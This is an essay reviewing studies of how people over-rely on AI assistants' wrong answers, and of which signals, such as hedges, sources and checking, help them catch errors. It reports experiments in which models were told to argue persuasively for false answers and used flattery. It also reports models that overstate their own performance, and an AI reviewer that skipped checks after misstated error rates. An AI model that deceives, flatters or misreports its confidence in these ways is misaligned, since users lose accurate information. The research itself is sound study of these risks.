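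Accuracy is a better measure of what the advice changed. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14.

The 14-point loss doesn't show that assistants make people worse at puzzles, because the test deliberately gave people wrong advice, which lowers accuracy. Participants with the assistant averaged about 51% across both kinds of question, slightly better than those without it. If people had used the chat the same way regardless of its quality, having it would have helped as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

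More worryingly, the errors had little effect on people's confidence. Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the model's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more questions with planted errors were not significantly less confident.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but a person can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI is available.

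The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer incorrectly. Stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, but every one they tried failed the question about Monica's vehicle.

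In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, by leaving a blank or writing something like "I don't know". People who could consult the AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants and showed them wrong answers that the model had given the first time. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

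The AI's answers also replaced some correct ones. When the researchers offered no payment for accuracy, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2% right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. I think that goes too far. Participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail, and someone who has found assistants reliable has a reason to accept the next answer. There was also no penalty for a wrong answer in the first two experiments, so people had little to gain from writing "I don't know". Tests that count only right answers reward language models for guessing in the same way.

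The results show that people didn't notice when their questions went beyond what the AI could answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether an AI that was usually right would reduce people's "I don't know" answers by as much.

### Learning to doubt an assistant

People use the same assistant many times, so they might learn from its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

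Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard and like to discuss, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The model was instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer and was allowed to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant.

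The third experiment, with 420 students, made the model's task especially difficult. The fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct, instead of having a conversation.

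The table gives the share of participants who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| The model's first four answers | After a conversation | After a bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| All right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| All right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

In the fifth conversation, the helpful model was wrong for the first time after four right answers, and 67% of the participants gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. Jones and colleagues' summary presents this figure as how often people trusted the helpful model, which is easy to misread as good judgement. Feedback helped protect people from a model that was always wrong, but not from a usually reliable model's first mistake. The second situation is closer to everyday use, since most assistants are right more often than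 not.

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 40 to 60 people. Even a model that had been wrong every time persuaded about half of the participants.

People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the fifth question was one that participants had answered with little confidence. About nine in ten adopted the model's answer, whether the model had previously been right every time, half the time or never. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched by chance.

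The first experiment used the same kind of question but gave feedback, and the rate fell to 61% for the model that had always been wrong. Participants in that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice, so people's stated trust in an assistant can be a poor guide to whether they rely on it.

Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on the model from the first conversation, and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the model proved reliable. Evidence of errors is often missing outside the laboratory. A person who asks about a historical date may never find out that the answer was wrong, and someone who gets bad career advice may not realize it for years.

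Knowledge gave people some protection against false arguments. Across the four experiments, when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, the model succeeded about 17 percentage points more often arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When they were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Unfortunately, people are most likely to consult an assistant about things they are unsure of.

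Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the model. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### Does the manner make the difference?

An old finding in psychology gives reason to suspect that they do. People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, for example because they have seen it before or because the print is clear. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) includes this "truth effect" among the weaknesses that make readers vulnerable to convincing falsehoods from language models.

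The truth effect may well make people more willing to believe assistants in general. But it can't easily explain why someone accepts one of an assistant's answers and rejects another, because nearly all its answers are easy to read. Experiments therefore tend to vary other aspects of style, such as how conversational or assertive an answer is.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked one question from a list and got an answer containing false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

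Participants who got the information in a more conversational form were more likely to find it credible, even when it was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style weakening the common belief that machines lack human qualities such as intuition. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the person's question.

This is direct evidence that the way an answer is put affects how credible people say it is. But the participants chose a sample question rather than asking about their own health, and the study did not measure whether they would act on the reply.

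The same experiment tested whether people would check the claims. Participants saw one of four versions of the assistant:

- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that they had to click, to check the answer against evidence, before they could continue
- the same kind of button, but optional
- no way to verify the answer

Nearly half of the participants who had a choice used the button, and the rest accepted or rejected a health claim without checking it. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the required button is a fairer test of whether checking changes minds. The optional button is closer to what assistants normally offer.

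Assertiveness seems to matter as well. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark errors in models' answers, and the workers missed more errors when the answers were assertive. Like Liao and Sundar, Hosking and colleagues measured how people judged answers rather than what they did with them.

Jones and colleagues measured what people did, and their results suggest that confident wording isn't enough by itself. The bare hint, "The correct answer is:" followed by the answer, was fluent and showed no sign of doubt. Yet only 17% of participants switched to the wrong answer after reading it, compared with 42% after a conversation.

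In the conversations, unlike the hints, the model gave reasons and calculations, answered objections and let participants ask questions. A person who changes their mind after a detailed but false calculation has responded to an argument rather than to good prose. The experiment can't show how much of the extra persuasion came from the reasons and how much from the way the model expressed them.

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another person instead of a model. The human advisers had the same instructions as the model, which were to argue for an assigned answer. Participants chose the answer GPT-5 argued for in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. In the first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

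Jones and colleagues describe this as people trusting AI advisers more than human ones. I'm not sure trust is the right explanation. The interface called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 guessed it was an AI. About half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded.

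GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the subject. Even when they had to defend the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. People may have found GPT-5 more persuasive because it usually made a better case.

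One element of style, flattery, did go with persuasion. When the model flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery also wasn't necessary, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive but flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

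In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators whose task was to find faults in models' answers. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. This is consistent with the idea that good prose makes errors harder to notice, but the study did not compare the same errors in good and bad prose, so difficult material or tiredness could also explain why the evaluators missed them.

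The evidence therefore supports the claim that a conversational or assertive style makes wrong answers seem more credible, which is weaker than what people usually claim. An assistant's ability to produce plausible reasons probably matters more when someone has to choose an answer. An experiment could test fluency itself by giving people the same true and false statements in smooth and clumsy prose. It would have to keep the reasons and the stated confidence the same in both versions.

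### How far do the experiments exaggerate?

*Low stakes.* Most participants had little reason to care about film costumes or lilies, and might be more careful with their own money or health. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by paying some people ten cents for each correct answer and taking away ten cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The table gives the share of questions that people declined.

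| Version of the experiment | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| AI on request, reminder with each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically, reminder with each question | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Payment made people ask for advice less often, and more of their answers were correct. But even with a reminder before every question, they declined far fewer questions than people without the AI. In the second version, paid participants with the AI got 16% of the questions right and declined 8%, so they got about 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without the AI.

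Shaw and Nave offered participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. Under these conditions, people who consulted the assistant rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because pay and feedback were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

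Pay and feedback improved participants' performance overall but did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. With pay and feedback, participants got 64% of questions right when they had no assistant and 46% when the assistant gave wrong answers. Without pay and feedback, they got 42% and 31%.

These experiments involved only cents, so they can't show how people would respond when more is at stake. A serious diagnosis or a large investment might make people much more careful, but it might also make them more anxious for an answer.

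Jones and colleagues told their model to mislead people, but ordinary assistants have no such instructions. An assistant that has made an honest mistake may back down when someone questions it. Their model occasionally gave up its assigned position, and when it did so during a disagreement, it persuaded only 8% of participants, compared with 71% when it held firm. The 48% for the model that was always wrong is therefore better read as the effect of a determined persuader than of an ordinary mistake.

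The objection is weaker for the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues used errors that their model had actually made, as did Spatharioti and colleagues in their experiment on choosing a car, where nobody who got a wrong figure checked it. Participants in an experiment may assume that the researchers have given them a decent tool, but Jones and colleagues told theirs that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

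The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used American adults with an average age of 37. Like the students, they adjusted to the model's record when they got feedback. But that experiment had no groups without feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without it comes only from students. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited people online, and Shaw and Nave used both laboratory and online participants. People in all of these groups relied too much on wrong answers.

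*Distrust of machines.* Some earlier studies found that people relied on computers less than they should, a tendency known as "algorithm aversion", while others found the opposite. The newer experiments also show signs of underuse. Shaw and Nave's participants ignored the chat on nearly half of the questions, which is one reason they got only 71% right even when the chat was set to give correct answers. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, among people who had no feedback and disagreed with a bare hint, only 25% changed their minds when the hint was correct, compared with 32% when it was incorrect.

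People can rely on an assistant both too little and too much within the same task. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found both problems among people using a chatbot to look for information. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Making everyone more suspicious would keep people from accepting some wrong answers, but it would also lead them to reject more correct ones.

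## Which signals help users doubt the wrong answers?

A good signal lowers reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table compares two signals using invented figures.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| A signal that lowers all reliance | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
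| A signal that discriminates | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

With the signal that lowers all reliance, the user loses 16 right answers and avoids four errors, while with the signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the user loses four right answers and avoids eight errors. Both signals would appear successful in an experiment that counted only wrong answers.

A signal can help users tell wrong answers from right ones by appearing mostly on the wrong ones, as "I'm not sure" would if a model used it when its answer was likely to be wrong. A signal can also help by getting users to check the answer, provided that the check exposes the error.

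### Doubt in words

Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, from high-school to professional level, and asked them how likely a language model's answers were to be right (summarised in UC Irvine, 2025). People consistently overestimated the accuracy of the model's ordinary answers, and its explanations did not help them judge which ones were right.

The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. Their estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

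Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A hedge at the start of a long, detailed answer may therefore do less to make users doubt it.

Wording matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how expressions of doubt in an AI's answers to medical questions affected users. According to Warren, Eser and colleagues in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), these expressions influenced both reliance and trust, but the effect depended heavily on the phrasing.

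A confidence percentage may be no clearer than a label such as "high confidence". Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred the percentage. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked, which gives a user little reason to check again.

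### Labels and disclaimers

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw a screenshot of one question and answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or dosing a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions contained an error, such as advice to water the plant every day. Many screenshots also had a high- or low-confidence indicator, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

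Participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.62 out of 5 when they carried a low-confidence indicator and 3.77 when they carried a high-confidence one. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. An indicator can therefore help people find errors only if low confidence appears mostly on wrong answers. Even if every wrong answer had been marked low-confidence and every right answer high-confidence, these ratings would have changed very little.

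The effect may be small because each person saw only one screenshot and had no decision to make. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study saw 40 answers, so they could compare different levels of confidence.

Marks on individual claims could be more useful than a label on the whole answer, since a long reply may contain one false sentence among many true ones, but the evidence is mixed. Warren and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which highlighting parts of an answer according to how factual they were made the answer easier to check. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

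General disclaimers, such as the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, are the same for every answer, so they don't show users which ones are wrong. They can help only by prompting people to check.

In an experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 participants read a chat in which a fictional assistant, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also saw a disclaimer about the assistant's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the assistant or how credible they found its answers.

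More than half of the participants (55%) failed a memory check about the data sources, but excluding those participants did not change the result. All the information in the chat was correct, so the experiment can't show whether a disclaimer would have helped anyone catch an error. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment accompanied false health claims, and it did not lower trust either.

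### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In a later experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether explanations and links to sources help (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

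| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased users' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own were a better signal, increasing agreement with right answers by six percentage points and reducing agreement with wrong ones by ten.

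People agreed with the bare wrong answers more often than with the bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered each question correctly. The effects might differ on questions that people usually get right on their first guess.

The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, people did best with sources alone, getting about 53% right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded the same way, they would have got about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both sources and explanations. Someone who accepted every answer would have got 90%, so with an accurate assistant, doubting right answers can lead to more mistakes than believing wrong ones.

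Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. People who chose to click may have been more careful anyway.

In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the rate of clicking was 64%, compared with 26% in the main experiment. People may check more when a researcher is watching.

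Sources can also reassure people who don't open them. When Theta was wrong, participants' confidence in their final answer averaged 4.9 out of 7 with the answer alone and 5.6 with an explanation and sources. The share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 26%. Kim and colleagues made sure the links were real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant sources could reassure people just as much without giving them any way to find the error.

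Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradiction like this, compared with 83% of those with a consistent explanation. Only three questions produced such contradictions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

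Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for readers. Highlighting would miss wrong answers that are consistent throughout, which people accepted most often.

### A search engine next to the chatbot

Most users can open a search engine whenever they doubt an assistant. *The Decision to Verify* tested whether this is enough to prevent overreliance. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that got half of them right. A button next to the chat opened Google results for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

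Whether people searched depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. How often people checked did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers.

The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict whether they got the answer right either. One reason may be that the researchers chose questions on which web pages disagree. For example, a 2001 study found that dolphins could recognise themselves in a mirror, making them the first non-primates shown to do so, but many pages list elephants as the first because a later study became more famous. A search could lead people to the same mistake as the chatbot. Searching would probably help more with an opening time or a tax rate published on an official page.

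People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than they usually did, so the difference may come from the kind of people who use several tools.

Everyone in this experiment could search, so it can't show how much searching helped. *The Decision to Verify* also reports that in Sunnie Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, web search reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than those without it.

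Participants who got a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who got a neutral version. Agreement with right answers seemed to rise by a similar amount, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to increase users' reliance on the chatbot whether or not its answers are right.

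### Do models have reliable doubts to express?

Hedges and confidence labels are useful only if a model's doubts have something to do with its errors. The wording also has to reflect those doubts. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how well the wording matches a model's internal confidence. They studied models that write out long reasoning before answering. For each step of the reasoning, they scored how decisive the wording was (D) and estimated the model's internal confidence (C), both from 0 to 1. The match between the two is

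F = 1 − |D − C|.

If the wording scores 0.9 and the internal confidence is 0.5, for example, F is 0.6.

Training a small Llama model on long examples of reasoning made it write more hesitations and corrections on graduate-level questions. The decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its internal confidence, as estimated partly from its hidden states, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A small Qwen model changed in much the same way. Users who see "wait, let me check that" in a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that it reflects real uncertainty.

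The wording was also only loosely related to accuracy. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters solved 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 6% of a set of expert questions from many fields, but the average decisiveness of its reasoning fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

Internal confidence is hard to measure. Gani and colleagues measured it in three ways, using token probabilities, hidden states and how consistently the model continued from the same point, and got different results for the same reasoning. Instructions that had improved the match in other models did not help the seven models in this study. All seven are open models and none is among today's leading ones, so current assistants may do better.

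Models can also misjudge how well they have just done. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people and four language models estimated their scores before and after several tasks. Both were overconfident at first. People typically lowered their estimates afterwards, while the models, if anything, became more overconfident.

The most extreme case was Gemini's attempt to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. It predicted about 10 correct answers, averaged fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. The researchers collected the data over two years, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

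An assistant's doubts about individual answers can be useful even if it estimates its total score poorly. In Kalai and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Trent Cash, who led the Carnegie Mellon study, suggests asking an assistant how confident it is in its answers to important questions. Low confidence is a good reason not to trust an answer, but high confidence is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

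### What users do outside the laboratory

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to AI assistants, using real conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. They used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned 28.7% of these answers by asking for support ("What is your source?"), disputing the answer or proposing a correction.

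Some users who carried on may have checked elsewhere without the records showing it. The analysis also leaves out answers that nobody replied to. The 28.7% is therefore how often users visibly questioned answers in these conversations, rather than the share of answers people verify. The study does not show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong.

People report checking more often than this might suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say they sometimes verify, so the two findings are compatible.

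Users were only slightly more likely to check answers that expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for differences such as topic and model, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of users who asked for support to those who carried on was about 10% higher for these answers than for others. Because the hedges were not part of an experiment, even this small difference may have another cause.

Answers also mentioned evidence far more often than they showed where to find it. About 32% referred to research, experts or another authority, while 1.3% contained a written web address. Correcting for mistakes made by the software that detected these references reduces the ratio of the two from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some links that users saw on screen may also be missing from the records. Even so, a phrase such as "according to the agency's official notice" can make an answer sound well sourced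 without giving the reader a source to open.

Failing to look for the source can have serious consequences. Biswas and Lin cite the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented. The court sanctioned the lawyers in 2023.

Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than help with writing (5%), probably because a person whose program still crashes can see that the advice failed.

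### What the signals cost

People may not prefer the format that best protects them from wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they got sources without an explanation. But they rated the justification for those answers at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.4 when the answers had both sources and an explanation. People also took longer with sources. When a wrong answer had no explanation, they spent 1.4 minutes on the question with sources and 0.9 minutes without them.

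Hedged answers can also make a poor impression, as they did on Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, so a developer who relies on users' ratings may remove useful expressions of doubt. But misplaced confidence can reduce trust. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator, compared with 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

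Warnings also take up attention, so an assistant has to use them sparingly. Suppose that, of the 100 answers in the first example, an assistant puts warnings on 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. A user who checks only those 20 answers can catch 12 errors. If every answer had a warning, the user would have to check all 100 to catch all 20 errors, and would probably stop long before that. But 8 of the 80 answers without warnings are still wrong, and the lack of a warning may make people less likely to check them.

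## When do the benefits outweigh the errors?

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what it is for. As Kalai and colleagues point out, an invented meaning for an abbreviation does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. A simple formula can help someone decide whether an assistant is worth using for a particular task:

gain = B − k − p[dR + (1 − d)C]

- *B* is the time the assistant saves before any checking.
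- *k* is the checking cost.
- *p* is the chance that the answer contains an error that matters.
- *d* is the chance that a check catches the error.
- *R* is the cost of repairing an error that the user catches.
- *C* is the cost of an error that the user doesn't catch.

The part in square brackets is the average loss from an error. For someone who doesn't check, k and d are both zero, so the gain is B − pC.

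The benefit of using an assistant depends on what the user would have done without it, such as writing a letter themselves, searching the web or guessing. These alternatives can also lead to errors, and any that the assistant helps the user avoid add to the benefit.

### A letter and a court citation

Suppose an assistant saves someone 20 minutes on a routine letter, but one draft in ten has a mistake, such as a wrong date. Reading the draft takes three minutes and catches nine mistakes in ten. Fixing each one takes five minutes. If a mistake goes out, apologizing for it takes 30 minutes.

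Now suppose an assistant saves a lawyer 20 minutes by finding a case to cite, but 5% of the cases it offers are invented. Looking up a case takes five minutes and exposes 98% of the invented ones, and finding a replacement takes 20 minutes. An invented case that reaches the court takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to deal with. These figures are illustrative, and both examples assume the person would have made no errors alone.

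| Minutes per use | Time saved | Checking | Average cost of errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, checked | 20 | 3 | 0.75 | 16.25 |
| Letter, unchecked | 20 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Citation, checked | 20 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Citation, unchecked | 20 | 0 | 100 | −80 |

The letter is worth delegating with or without a check. Reading it over takes slightly more time than it saves, though that would change if a mistake wasted 40 minutes instead of 30. The citation is worth delegating only with a check. Without one, the assistant would have to be right more than 99% of the time. This threshold comes from the L/(1 + L) rule for when a model should answer, with the penalty L set to 99.

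One unchecked citation cancels the gain of between six and seven checked ones, so lawyers have to check at least 87% of citations to gain overall. It is unclear how many people check that often. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, which could mean they check far fewer than 87% of answers.

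If a lawyer working alone would have cited a wrong case once in 200 times, and lost as much time to each error, the assistant's gain rises by 10 minutes, but leaving the citation unchecked still loses 70 minutes.

The 2,000 minutes is a plausible order of magnitude. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in Delaware. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed case-ending sanctions and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. At an assumed $300 an hour, those sums equal 600 and 7,800 minutes of work. At either figure, the assistant saves time only if the lawyer checks the citation. Some invented citations go unnoticed and lead to no penalty, but the sums also leave out lost clients and damaged reputations.

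### How good does a check have to be?

The benefits of a checked citation outweigh the errors only if the check catches at least 86% of them. Looking up whether a case exists might do that, but people reviewing longer work often miss a much larger share of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. They also rejected 10% of the correct ratings, which the formula doesn't account for.

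With a catch rate of 30%, the checked citation would lose 55 minutes, while the letter would still gain almost 15.

Checking is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than it costs, that is, when

p × d × (C − R) > k.

The error rate has to be above about 13% for the letter, but only above 0.26% for the citation. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.26%, a lawyer would have to check about 1,160 citations in a row without finding an error.

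People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), and κ is the average time it takes to find one. The best policy is to keep checking until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. When the error rate p is above the threshold p* = κ/(C − R), this gives a checking time of

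V = κ ln(p/p*).

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and C at 600, the threshold is 0.85%. Someone using an assistant with a 10% error rate should check for about 12 minutes, and someone using an assistant with a 1% error rate for less than a minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. In this model, a more accurate assistant makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it fails for some other curves.

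### How a better model can do worse

If lawyers check 90% of their citations, they gain about 3 minutes per citation on average. If a new model then halves the rate of invented cases to 2.5%, they gain 13.5 minutes per checked citation and lose 30 minutes per unchecked one.

| Error rate | Share checked | Average gain per citation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | about 3 minutes |
| 2.5% | 90% | about 9 minutes |
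| 2.5% | 50% | about −8 minutes |

The new model triples the gain if the lawyers keep checking citations as before. If they check only half of them, they end up worse off than with the old model. They have to check at least 76% to benefit from the new model.

The drop from 90% to 50% is invented, but people do put in less effort when they have better advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. Some recruiters received recommendations from an algorithm whose quality they knew. Those with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé and judged the candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who had the most to add. The algorithm was not a conversational assistant, so the size of the effect may be different for those.

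Checking less isn't always a mistake. A more accurate model can't hurt someone who knows its error rate, chooses the best amount of checking and bears all the consequences, because they could always keep checking as before. In the example, the lawyers lose because they stop making checks that are still worthwhile. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of workers who divide their time between projects. A more capable AI improves joint results when workers judge it accurately, but can make them worse when workers overrate it. Underrating it only slows the improvement.

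In Lijo's model, with the same figures as before, someone who underestimates the assistant's error rate tenfold can save about 12 minutes of work per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once uncaught errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked financial figures in briefs drafted by another AI. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each uncaught error as 10 hours of lost time. In 40 reviews where the reviewer knew the true error rate of 30%, it let no wrong figures through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors later. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help, because the reviewer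 often repeated the warning and then checked nothing. The experiment used one AI model and told it how much time lookups and errors would take, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how people would behave.

Rarer errors can also be harder to spot. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets, so checking very accurate output can take more effort. If halving the rate of invented cases lowered the lawyers' catch rate from 98% to 90%, even those who checked every citation would gain only about 9.6 minutes instead of 12.

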